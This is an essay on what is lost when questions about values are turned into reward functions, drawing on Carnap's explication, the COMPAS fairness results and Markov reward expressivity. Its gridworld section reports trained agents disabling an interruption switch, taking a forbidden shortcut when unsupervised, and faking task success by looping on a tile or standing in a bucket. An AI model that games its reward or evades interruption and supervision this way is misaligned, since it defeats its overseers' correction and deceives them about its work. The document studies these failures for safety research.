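# What is lost when philosophical questions about values are recast as reward maximization

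## What does it mean to recast a question about values as reward maximization?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Engineers have used it to train programs to play backgammon and Go and to steer robots, and it now has a large influence on how language models answer people. Someone has to write the rule that determines the reward. Over roughly the past decade, a growing number of researchers have proposed writing that rule to cover questions people normally argue over rather than compute, such as which harms a machine should avoid, when it should let people switch it off, and what it means for a machine to act well.

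Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a view on which moral good and evil are "nothing but further user-specified goals". A designer can therefore give them their own reward function or include them in the one for the machine's task, and then apply standard techniques. Knoks and Slavkovik call this approach sensible but very general, and they complain that people who follow it tend to skip the moral philosophy.

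### The standard model

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states (ways the world can be), a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action), and a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, with higher numbers being better. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is everything else. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation.

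Rewards arrive one step at a time, so the designer needs a way of adding them up. The usual sum is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Chance plays a part in most environments, so the same policy can earn different returns on different runs, and the objective concerns the average:

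find the policy π that maximizes E[G | π]

where E stands for the expected value, the average over all possible runs weighted by their probability. "Reward maximization" means this and no more. In most applications the agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities and has to learn from what happens when it acts. How many goals fit the format is a separate dispute, in which Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis has it that all of them do.

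Even the discount factor, γ, reflects some of the designer's intentions. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends, and it favours getting things done sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy leaves the choice of γ to the designer, like the choice of reward function, and adds that it has to reflect the behaviour the designer wants.

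### The price of a vase

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster by doing so. Some invented numbers make the case exact. Suppose the robot earns 10 for reaching a patch of dust. The short route goes through the vase. Going around costs 2, in time and battery. The designer sets a penalty c for breaking the vase. Without discounting, the returns are:

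- short route: 10 − c
- detour: 10 − 2 = 8

Suppose a robot gains 2 units of reward by taking a route that breaks a vase, and loses c units for breaking it. A robot that maximizes return breaks the vase exactly when c is below 2. The question of how much the vase matters has been replaced by the question of what number c is.

One gain is that two people who disagree about the robot can now find out whether their disagreement affects its behaviour. If one thinks c should be 3 and the other thinks 3 million, it makes no difference in this room, because the robot goes around the vase with either value. If the detour reduced the reward by 50, the robot would go around only with the larger value. For the same reason, a designer who sees the robot avoid the vase in the first room learns only that c is at least 2.

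Choosing a value for c also determines how much risk the robot will take with the vase, even if nobody considered that question. Suppose the short route breaks the vase only one time in ten. The expected penalty is then c/10, and the robot takes the short route whenever c is below 20. A person might hold separate views about what the vase is worth and about which risks one may take with other people's property, but c expresses only the first, and averaging over outcomes determines the second.

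Discounting also affects whether the robot spares the vase. Suppose the detour carries no penalty of its own but takes 17 steps instead of 15, and the vase stands right at the start of the short route. At γ = 0.99, the delay lowers the value of the dust by about 0.17, so any larger penalty for breaking the vase protects it. At γ = 0.9, the delay lowers the value by about 0.39. A penalty of 0.3 therefore protects the vase at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9, even though whoever set γ probably did not have the vase in mind.

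c also leaves out whose vase it is, whether the robot could have asked, and whether an apology or a replacement would put things right. A designer can restore some of this by adding states, actions (such as "ask the owner", with a penalty of 1) and more penalties, but each addition needs its own number.

### Three meanings of "reward"

So far c has been part of a definition of the goal. It determines what counts as better and worse, and anyone can use it to score a robot's conduct, even if somebody programmed the robot by hand and never trained it on rewards.

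"Reward" also names a training signal, the number a learning algorithm uses to adjust the policy. Designers sometimes make this signal differ from the real goal on purpose. When the goal itself rarely produces a reward, they often add small rewards for steps in the right direction, a practice called reward shaping. Even a slight departure from the goal can ruin the training. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if each state has a fixed score and the bonus for moving from one state to the next equals γ times the next state's score minus the present state's score.

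Finally, people use "reward" for what the trained agent values, if it values anything. This sense has the loosest link to the reward used in training. If every vase in training was blue, a robot trained with a penalty of 5 may have learned to steer around blue objects, and nothing in the robot has to correspond to the number 5. Whether training on a reward produces an agent that cares about what the reward expresses is an empirical question, which the definition of return does not settle.

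The three are easy to tell apart in one current example. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out in prose the values that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and they generally favour good judgment over strict rules. Their statement of the goal contains no reward function, and numbers are introduced only when somebody has to turn it into training. Anthropic uses the document in training, and describes the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as aiming at behaviour that aligns with it. Askell and colleagues warn that the models' behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

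### Why researchers wanted the conversion

When Amodei and colleagues wrote, public debate about AI accidents focused largely on extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines. They thought such scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", so they proposed "concrete open technical problems" that were "ready for experimentation today", sorted by where the design goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, which leads to harmful side effects or to reward hacking, where the agent scores well through a loophole. The objective may be right but impractical to evaluate often. Or the objective may be fine but the problem may be in learning, because the agent tries something disastrous while exploring or meets conditions unlike those it trained in.

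The vase example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows the approach at its best. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it. But an office contains many other things the robot could damage, such as electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list them all. The paper points out that an objective that mentions one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to the rest. In the terms used above, whatever the designer forgets has c = 0, and the robot will wreck it for even a tiny gain. This problem applies to instructions in general, and the formalism makes it hard to miss. Among other remedies, the paper suggests a general penalty for changing the environment. It also proposes an experiment in which an agent has to move a block in a toy world full of vases, with the obstacles rearranged every episode, to see whether it learns to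 avoid them without being told to. The paper distinguishes formal rewards from what the designer wants, describing them as an attempt to capture the designer's "informal intent".

A group at DeepMind built such toy worlds the following year. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the wider effort as turning concerns about AI into "technical problems on which we can make direct progress", and gives most of the arguments for doing so. Failures are easy to see in a small world, and an algorithm that misbehaves on a board of at most ten squares by ten is unlikely to do better in a real warehouse. Shared tests also let people compare methods. Leike and colleagues cite MNIST and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that sped up research on image recognition, and hope for safety competitions one day.

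Formal problems also allow proofs. One of the gridworlds contains a tile that switches the agent off half the time, and a button that disables the switch. Earlier theoretical work by Orseau and Armstrong had implied that algorithms that learn the value of the best policy, whatever the agent actually does, would be indifferent to such interruptions, while algorithms that learn the value of the agent's current behavior would not. Leike and colleagues trained one algorithm of each kind. A2C, which learns the value of its current behavior, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which learns the value of the best policy, ignored the button, but only after a small change to how it recorded interrupted actions. It is hard to see how discussing deference in ordinary language could have produced this result.

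### The visible reward and the hidden one

Each gridworld has two scoring rules. The agent receives a visible reward R, while the experimenters compute a performance function R*, which the agent never sees and which represents what they actually want. When R and R* agree, the problem is robustness: the agent has the right objective but may still fail to achieve it. Leike and colleagues call cases where the two differ specification problems, and they suspect that these deserve priority. An agent that lacks robustness loses reward, so it has an incentive to improve, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function.

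In the world about side effects, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The short path pushes a box somewhere the agent can't move it back from, while a longer path moves the box aside reversibly. R* equals R minus 5 if the box ends up against a wall, or R minus 10 if it ends up in a corner. This is the same problem as the vase, except that R* specifies how bad the side effect is. A box stuck in a corner is as bad as ten extra steps.

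Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow for a million steps each. In four of the specification worlds, both learned to collect plenty of R while scoring poorly on R*:

| World | What R pays for | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Reaching the goal quickly | To ignore whether the box can be moved back |
| Absent supervisor | Reaching the goal, minus 30 for a forbidden shortcut if a supervisor is present | To take the shortcut when the supervisor is away |
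| Boat race | Entering arrow tiles in the right direction | To go back and forth on a tile instead of finishing laps |
| Tomato watering | Tomatoes that look watered | To stand in a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |

The agents maximized the reward they received, and Leike and colleagues say they expected the failure because neither algorithm has any mechanism for dealing with it. The experiments are useful mainly as a catalogue of how an omission in R shows up in behaviour.

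For questions about values, the most relevant function is R*, which scores how well an agent does what the experimenters want. They could write it down because they had built the world and knew what they wanted from it. They concede that each R* fits one gridworld and need not generalize, and that in real cases the desired behaviour defines R* only implicitly, so neither the agent nor the human designer has access to it. Even in a toy world, whoever writes R* must decide how much weight to give finishing the task relative to doing it safely, since an agent that stands still does no harm yet can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

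Later papers have defined R* differently for the same gridworlds. In one gridworld, the agent passes a flask of whisky, and drinking it gives a bonus of 5 but makes most of the agent's later moves random. Leike and colleagues counted the bonus towards performance as well, so drinking was just a bad strategy and the world tested robustness. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which tests agents in five of the gridworlds, subtracts the 5 from the hidden score. The rules of movement are the same, but the visible reward now includes a bonus that the hidden score does not, so the world tests specification. No experiment could show which version has the right R*. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also uses the gridworlds, and reports visible and hidden rewards separately for a modern language model.

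### Rewards for language models in 2026

For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is what it writes next, and the reward often comes once, for the whole answer. The reward has three main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is trained to score well with it, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call this the dominant way of aligning models with human preferences, but criticize it for producing a single opaque score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers keep the same objective but replace the reward model with the check.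 Even with a perfect check, developers still have to decide how much to discourage long reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trains different reasoning modes with different length penalties. For open-ended work such as comments on an essay, *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) finds a single right-or-wrong signal too coarse and human preferences too subjective, and uses written rubrics instead.

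A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) describe a common form in which a judge, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted sum of the marks divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 3 for asking what medication they take, and minus 4 for recommending a dose without knowing their history. An answer that calls for the ambulance and also recommends a dose scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. An answer that only asks about medication scores 3/8, or 0.375, so training favours the answer that never mentions an ambulance. The first answer would score higher if the penalty for the careless dose were less than 2. Plesner and colleagues add that deciding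 whether an answer meets a criterion is a judgment call, which no judge, human or machine, makes perfectly. But a perfect judge would not fix the chest pain example, because every mark in it is already correct and the fault is in the size of the penalty.

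## When does making a question precise change the question?

A rubric for grading answers about chest pain replaces the loose idea of a good answer with an exact one, a weighted sum of marks. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication and described it in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

To explicate a concept is to replace it, for some purpose, with a more exact one. Carnap noticed something odd about the task. If a chemist asks what happens when a current passes through water, both the question and the answer can be exact. In explication the starting point is inexact, since otherwise nobody would need the explication, and so nobody can prove that a proposed replacement is correct. One can only ask whether it is satisfactory, and whether something else would be more so. Carnap gave four criteria:

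- similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed
- exactness: explicit rules govern its use and connect it to other scientific concepts
- fruitfulness: it helps people to state general laws or prove theorems
- simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria permit

He also wanted people to settle in advance which use of a word they had in mind, and to give examples of what they did and didn't mean. He complained that philosophers ask "What is justice?" and start answering straight away.

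### Fish and temperature

People once used "fish" for roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, cold-blooded vertebrates that breathe through gills, and Carnap calls the new concept *piscis*. In his view, nobody had been wrong to call a whale a fish. The zoologists changed a rule of language, although factual discoveries gave them reason to. They could have chosen an equally exact concept that included whales, but they preferred *piscis* because the animals in it have much more in common, so zoologists can make more generalizations about them.

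The new concept here is more fruitful but less similar to the old one. That seems harmless for zoologists, because they want general truths about animals. A court deciding whether a tax on fish oil covers whale oil has a different purpose, and might do better with the old concept.

Carnap's other main example is heat. People first sorted things into warm and cold, then compared their warmth, and finally measured their temperature. Similarity requires only that the thing that feels warmer usually has the higher temperature. A moderately heated room, for example, feels warmer to someone coming in from the cold than to the same person coming from an overheated room, even if the thermometer shows no change. People now say that they were mistaken about the room, so the word "warmer" has itself changed its meaning. Physicists could have stayed closer to the old concept by ruling that two things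 have the same temperature whenever they feel equally warm, but this would have complicated both the measurements and the laws.

Exactness alone does not make an explication successful. Carnap mentions psychological quantities that researchers defined by exact tests but later dropped because they found no laws connecting those quantities with anything else. He also criticizes writers who thought they had explicated probability when they had only listed axioms for it. Maher (2007) explains in *Explication Defended* that the axioms leave almost every particular probability open, whereas Carnap fixed every value of the function he proposed. By that standard, a reward function with a penalty c for breaking a vase is unfinished until c has a value.

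### Strawson's objection

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. He thought science could not take over certain uses of language, including pleading in court and judging people's characters, so his objection applies directly to words like "fair" and "harm".

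Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, argues that most commentators repeat Strawson's slogan but miss his argument. Strawson was concerned with puzzles in which every step seems right but the conclusion seems unacceptable. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there is no reason to say that only one of the two people is mistaken. It seems to follow that the plate is neither warm nor cold, nor anything of the kind. Solving the puzzle requires finding the faulty step and explaining why it looked sound.

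If we replace "warm" with temperature, at least one of the two people is wrong, because the plate has one temperature, which a thermometer can measure. This removes the puzzle without solving it. We still don't know whether a person can be wrong about whether a plate is warm in the way he can be wrong about its temperature, or why that idea seems odd. On Pinder's reading, everyday concepts serve several purposes at once, and the puzzles come from how these purposes interact. "Warm" may describe both a property of the plate and how the plate feels, whereas temperature describes only the property, so the puzzle cannot arise.

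Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but crude. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a precision cutting instrument, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem by changing tools. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, he also thought that many traditional problems arose only from vague wording, in which case nothing is lost when they disappear.

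Maher defends explication but thinks the pocketknife reply fails, because the bacteriologist wasn't asking about the pocketknife, whereas someone puzzled by an everyday concept is asking about that concept. Anyone who proposes a substitute must also understand the old concept well enough to judge whether the substitute will serve the same purposes.

Maher's own defence is more modest. Suppose we want to know whether an ordinary sentence S is true. We can write a counterpart, S′, using exact concepts, and prove or refute S′. This does not settle S, but it helps. Writing S′ often shows that S was ambiguous or incomplete. If the exact concepts have matched the ordinary ones in other cases, we have some reason to expect a match here. We can also translate the proof back into ordinary words and see whether it still convinces us.

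Maher's example is a claim by the philosopher Jean Nicod that a law of the form "All F are G" becomes more probable when someone finds a thing that is both F and G. An exact version of the claim has to specify what other evidence is available, which Nicod hadn't done. Maher specified that there was none and proved that the resulting claim is false. He then put the proof back into everyday terms and found that it still made sense.

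Pinder accepts that this works, but shows that it doesn't answer Strawson's objection. Maher keeps both concepts in use and carries results from one to the other, which Pinder calls partial explication. Strawson was objecting to full explication, where people stop using the old concept in that discussion and so can't carry results back to it. Pinder therefore keeps a weaker version of the objection, which is that if a concept gives rise to a puzzle, fully replacing it with one designed for science will typically change the subject.

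Changing a concept is a fault only if people wanted to understand the old one. In 2006 astronomers defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is nearly round under its own gravity and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which excluded Pluto. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats this as a largely unproblematic case, and Pinder points out that the astronomers wanted a principled classification, not an explanation of the everyday idea of a planet. He leaves open whether questions about how people ought to act fit any of the kinds of problem he discusses.

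The distinction between partial and full explication matters for reward functions. Designers discussing a penalty for harm can compare it with the ordinary concept of harm, but the learning algorithm has only the penalty. In training, the penalty therefore always fully replaces the ordinary concept, which has an effect only if people keep using it to check what the agent does.

### The paradox of adequate formalization

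Strawson had a different complaint about exact concepts that stay close to ordinary ones. He granted that they could help, but thought the help came from explaining how the exact concept relates to the ordinary one. On his view, anyone who can explain that already understands the ordinary concept and hardly needs the exact one.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, see a general difficulty behind both complaints and call it the paradox of adequate formalization. A formalism has to be faithful to the informal concept it formalizes, but to be worth having, it also has to reveal something people did not already know. The more it adds to the informal concept, the less clear it is that it still concerns that concept.

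Each time Greek logicians made their account of argument more exact, they excluded arguments that people actually use. Debaters in Plato's Academy used many kinds of argument, including analogy and example. Aristotle defined a deductive argument as one whose conclusion follows of necessity, which excluded both. His formal system was narrower still, covering only arguments with two premises, built from four sentence forms such as "All A is B" and "No A is B".

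Dutilh Novaes and Reck still recommend formalizing, partly because formulas protect people from their own biases. They cite the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review of 20 studies that compared trained professionals with simple statistical rules. In a typical study, 14 counsellors predicted students' first-year grades using a 45-minute interview, school grades, several aptitude tests and a personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one test was more accurate than 11 of them. In later research, such formulas did better than experts in about 60% of comparisons and equally well in the rest. Experts also contradict themselves, as radiologists do 20% of the time when they look at the same chest X-ray on different days.

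This is good evidence for formulas that predict, because the students later got grades that anyone could compare with the predictions. But when a formula scores how well a machine has behaved, no later event shows what the score should have been. The nearest substitute is to compare the formula with people's judgments. Pinder describes an experiment by Jonah Schupbach in which people watched balls being drawn from one of two urns and judged, after each draw, how well each urn would explain the results so far. One formula for explanatory power came closer to their judgments, on average, than its rivals. A similar experiment could test a formula for harm, but a good match would show only that the formula fits the participants' judgments, and the participants might disagree with one another or be wrong.

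"Paradox" may also be too strong a word. A referee suggested to Dutilh Novaes and Reck that they were describing a trade-off, and they insisted it was something stronger. But a formalism can match what people already believe and still surprise them, because people rarely see everything that follows from their beliefs. The argument over fairness in criminal risk scores is an example.

### Two definitions of a fair risk score

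Courts in Broward County, Florida, used a program called COMPAS, made by Northpointe, to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. "Machine Bias", a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica, found that among defendants who did not reoffend in the two years after they were scored, COMPAS had rated black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that its scores meant about the same for both groups, since similar shares of the black and white defendants with high scores did reoffend.

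ProPublica and Northpointe were using different definitions of fairness. ProPublica wanted equal false positive rates, meaning that the program should flag the same share of people who will not reoffend in each group. Northpointe wanted equal predictive value, meaning that the same share of flagged people in each group should turn out to reoffend. Some invented numbers show how a program can meet one definition but not the other.

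| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Predictive value | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

The program flags 80% of reoffenders in both groups, and 80% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. Yet people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B.

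Better engineering would not remove the conflict. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, t the share of those reoffenders whom the program flags, and v the predictive value. In a group of n people, the program flags tpn people correctly. These make up a share v of everyone it flags, so it flags tpn(1 − v)/v people wrongly. Dividing by the (1 − p)n people who do not reoffend gives

false positive rate = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

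Suppose a program flags the same share of reoffenders in two groups, and the same share of the people it flags in each group reoffend. If one group reoffends at a higher rate, the false positive rate for that group must also be higher, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly. Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relation in "Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact" (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for graded risk scores in "Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (2016).

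The program can also satisfy one of the definitions without becoming fairer. If it flags another 12 people in Group B, none of whom would have reoffended, the false positive rate becomes 20% in both groups, which satisfies ProPublica's definition. But those 12 people are worse off, and nobody in Group A has gained anything.

In "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues warned of the "formalism trap", the mistake of expecting a mathematical definition to capture the full meaning of a social concept like fairness. Such concepts depend on procedure and context, and people contest them. The table leaves out whether defendants could see and challenge their scores, and whether a judge used a high score to refuse bail or to offer help. It also takes the rates of reoffending as given. Official records show only the offences that came to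 light, so a difference in p may partly reflect where the police looked.

All of this counts against anyone who picks one of the equations and declares the program fair, but much less against the proof. Before the proof, a person could reasonably hope that a better program would satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe. Now we know that no program can do so while the groups' reoffending rates differ and predictions are imperfect, unless it catches a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in the other. Nobody had to give up the ordinary word "fair" to learn this. People had been using the word for several different demands, and stating each one exactly showed that they could not all be met.

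The proof does not show which definition to give up. Baumgartner, in *Informal Reasoning & Logical Formalization*, finds the same limit in logic. Bertrand Russell and Strawson disagreed about whether "The present king of France is wise" implies that there is a present king of France. Each analysed the sentence to fit his own view, and Baumgartner concludes that the formulas reflected the disagreement without settling it. He also holds that when a formalization conflicts with an informal judgment about an argument, we must always give up the formalization. That seems too strong as a general rule about formal methods, since in the fairness case we had to give up the informal belief that a program could meet every demand.

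### Four tests

Reward functions can go wrong in the same ways when people offer them as answers to questions about values, and four tests help show where.

1. Does the formula agree with people on clear cases? This is Carnap's similarity. The chest pain rubric fails, because it favours the answer that never mentions an ambulance. Some disagreements are acceptable, but the designer should have a reason for each, as the zoologists had for excluding whales.

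2. Does the formal result answer the question that people first asked? Somebody has to translate it back into ordinary words, as Maher did with Nicod's claim. If the question was whether a program is fair, and the result is that its false positive rates are equal, there is still an argument to make.

3. Which free parameters carry the disputed content, and does anyone declare this? A free parameter is a quantity or choice that a formal model needs but does not determine, such as the penalty for the vase or the choice between ProPublica's definition and Northpointe's. Every model has some. The trouble starts when the parameter contains the whole disagreement and the designer presents the result as a technical finding.

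4. What do people know afterwards that they did not know before? Carnap looked for laws and theorems. Pinder suggests judging fruitfulness by the purpose for which people introduced the concept, which suits questions about values better. If the purpose was only to give an algorithm something to maximize, though, any number would do, so success at that is no evidence that anyone has learned something about the value.

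## Which goals can a reward function express?

The four tests apply to a reward function that somebody has already written. Some goals may be impossible to express as a reward function, however carefully the numbers are chosen. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that no such goals exist. According to his reward hypothesis, everything people mean by a goal or a purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward.

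A lot depends on whether he is right. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy and Sutton are both right, anyone who solves reinforcement learning has done enough to build AI. (The reward-is-enough hypothesis of 2021 is a separate claim, about how intelligence and its abilities come about.)

The reward hypothesis is a claim about what people "mean by goals," and nobody can prove or refute such a claim until it is exact. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) makes it exact and states the conditions a goal has to meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or rejecting it.

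### Goals as preferences

Bowling and colleagues define a history as a finite sequence of observations and actions, containing everything the agent has seen and done so far. Because of chance, an agent can rarely choose a history directly. It chooses a policy, and the policy and the environment together give each history some probability. In their account, a goal is a preference between these probability distributions, which decision theorists call lotteries. One policy serves the goal better than another if, from some point onwards, it always gives the better lottery over histories.

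Four conditions on preferences come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published them in the 1940s:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Liking an apple and a banana equally is allowed, but having no view is not.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
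- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, as long as the agent gets the same thing otherwise.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every ordinary gain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions exactly when some utility function u gives each outcome a number such that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. The preferences determine these numbers except for the zero point and the unit, as the same temperature has different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

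The function u assigns a score to a whole history, whereas a reward is given at each step. Designers nearly always want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to get one.

### The fifth axiom

They call it temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the lottery that starts with t and then continues as A. The axiom says that each step t has a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). In terms of utility:

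u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

If γ(t) is 1, the step does not change how much better A is than B. Suppose a coin toss decides between a holiday and a day at work, and an hour's delay has to come before one of them. An agent with γ(t) = 1 does not care which one is delayed.

The Markov Reward Theorem states that a goal satisfies all five axioms exactly when its utility has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

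where h is any history that follows t, r(t) is the reward for the step, and the empty history has utility 0. Applying the formula again and again gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on. This is the usual return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

To prove this, let B be the empty history, so that u(B) is 0 and t·B is the step t. The fifth axiom then becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), and we can call u(t) the reward r(t). Conversely, if utility has this form, then for any histories A and B, subtracting u(t·B) from u(t·A) cancels the r(t) terms and leaves the fifth axiom.

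The axiom mostly stops the past from changing how the agent ranks possible futures. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) called this condition memorylessness and proved that adding it to the first four axioms gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Bowling and colleagues also require the multiplier to be at most 1.

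Many ordinary moral goals are not memoryless. Suppose Ann would rather go to the cinema than help her neighbour move house, unless she has promised to help. Her promise reverses her preference. Under a Markov reward, putting the promise before both options only multiplies the difference in their value by a number between 0 and 1, which can't reverse it, so no Markov reward fits Ann's preferences. Gratitude, apology and punishment raise the same problem because they also depend on what happened earlier.

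The usual fix is to add the promise to the state, so that every later state records whether Ann still has a promise to keep. A Markov reward can then penalize her for breaking it. This works, but somebody has to decide that the state should record promises and need not record, for example, what Ann was wearing when she made them. The choice of state is therefore a free parameter, and in this case making it requires a moral judgment.

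### Left or right, but never both

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of goals that no Markov reward can express. In one, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A rule of the road that allows driving on the left everywhere or on the right everywhere, but not a mix of the two, has the same structure.

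Suppose a car drives along a coast road and then a hill road, and the side it drives on doesn't affect where it goes next. A Markov reward consists of four numbers: a for driving on the left on the coast, b for the right on the coast, c for the left on the hill, and d for the right on the hill.

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Left on both roads | a + γc |
| Right on both roads | b + γd |
| Left on the coast, right on the hill | a + γd |
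| Right on the coast, left on the hill | b + γc |

The returns of the two consistent policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the returns of the two mixed policies. The designer therefore can't pick numbers that give both consistent policies a higher return than both mixed ones. If the consistent policies tie for the highest return, the mixed policies have that return too.

A Markov reward cannot express the rule that a car may drive on either side of the road as long as it keeps to the same side everywhere, because the reward determines the best actions separately for each state. If driving on the left is a best action on the coast and driving on the right is a best action on the hill, then a policy that does both is also optimal. To rule that policy out, the best actions on the hill would have to depend on what the car did on the coast. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations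 of Markovian Rewards* that, for every Markov reward, each state has a list of best actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always chooses from these lists.

A designer could reward driving on the left. The car would never mix sides, but it would also drive on the left in France. The original goal allowed either side because only consistency mattered, and this reward doesn't capture that. A reward could capture it if the designer again enlarged the state, this time to record which side the car took first.

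### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a reward-maximizing agent, Bob. They separate the question of what a task is from the question of how Alice can convey it to Bob, and suggest that reward answers only the question of how to convey it. On this view, Alice needs to have settled what she wants before she writes a reward. They consider three forms her task might take:

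- a set of acceptable policies, as in the driving example
- a partial ordering of policies, where Alice might mark some as great, some as good and some as terrible, and leave others unranked
- a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or else at least get partway within twenty.

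For each form, they prove that some task in some environment has no suitable Markov reward. They also provide algorithms that take a finite environment and a task, and either produce a reward that expresses the task or report that none exists. The algorithms turn each comparison between policies into an inequality between sums of unknown rewards, like those in the driving table, and standard methods can solve such inequalities efficiently. One benefit of formalization is therefore that a designer who has spent weeks adjusting penalties can find out that no penalties would work.

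Abel and colleagues then tested how often a set of acceptable policies has no Markov reward. Their environments usually had four states and three actions, which allows 81 policies, and usually two of these counted as acceptable. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment, the number of acceptable policies, and how much these policies differed. For each setting, they ran the algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. It was higher when the acceptable policies only had to beat all the others and didn't have to tie with each other.

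The failures therefore extend beyond a few contrived cases. But the experiment drew policies at random, which is not how people choose their goals, so it cannot show how often a designer with an ordinary purpose would run into the problem.

In another experiment, an agent had to cross a four-by-three grid containing a goal and a fire. It slipped sideways 35% of the time. Alice accepted two extremely cautious policies, in which an agent next to the fire keeps choosing a safe direction until a slip carries it onwards. Abel and colleagues computed a reward from these policies and trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, in 50 runs of 250 short episodes. Agents trained with the computed reward quickly learned an acceptable policy, while those trained with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire ended up with slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues do not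 conclude that the usual reward is worse, since it expresses a different objective. They attribute the fast learning to how much information the agent already had from Alice's policies.

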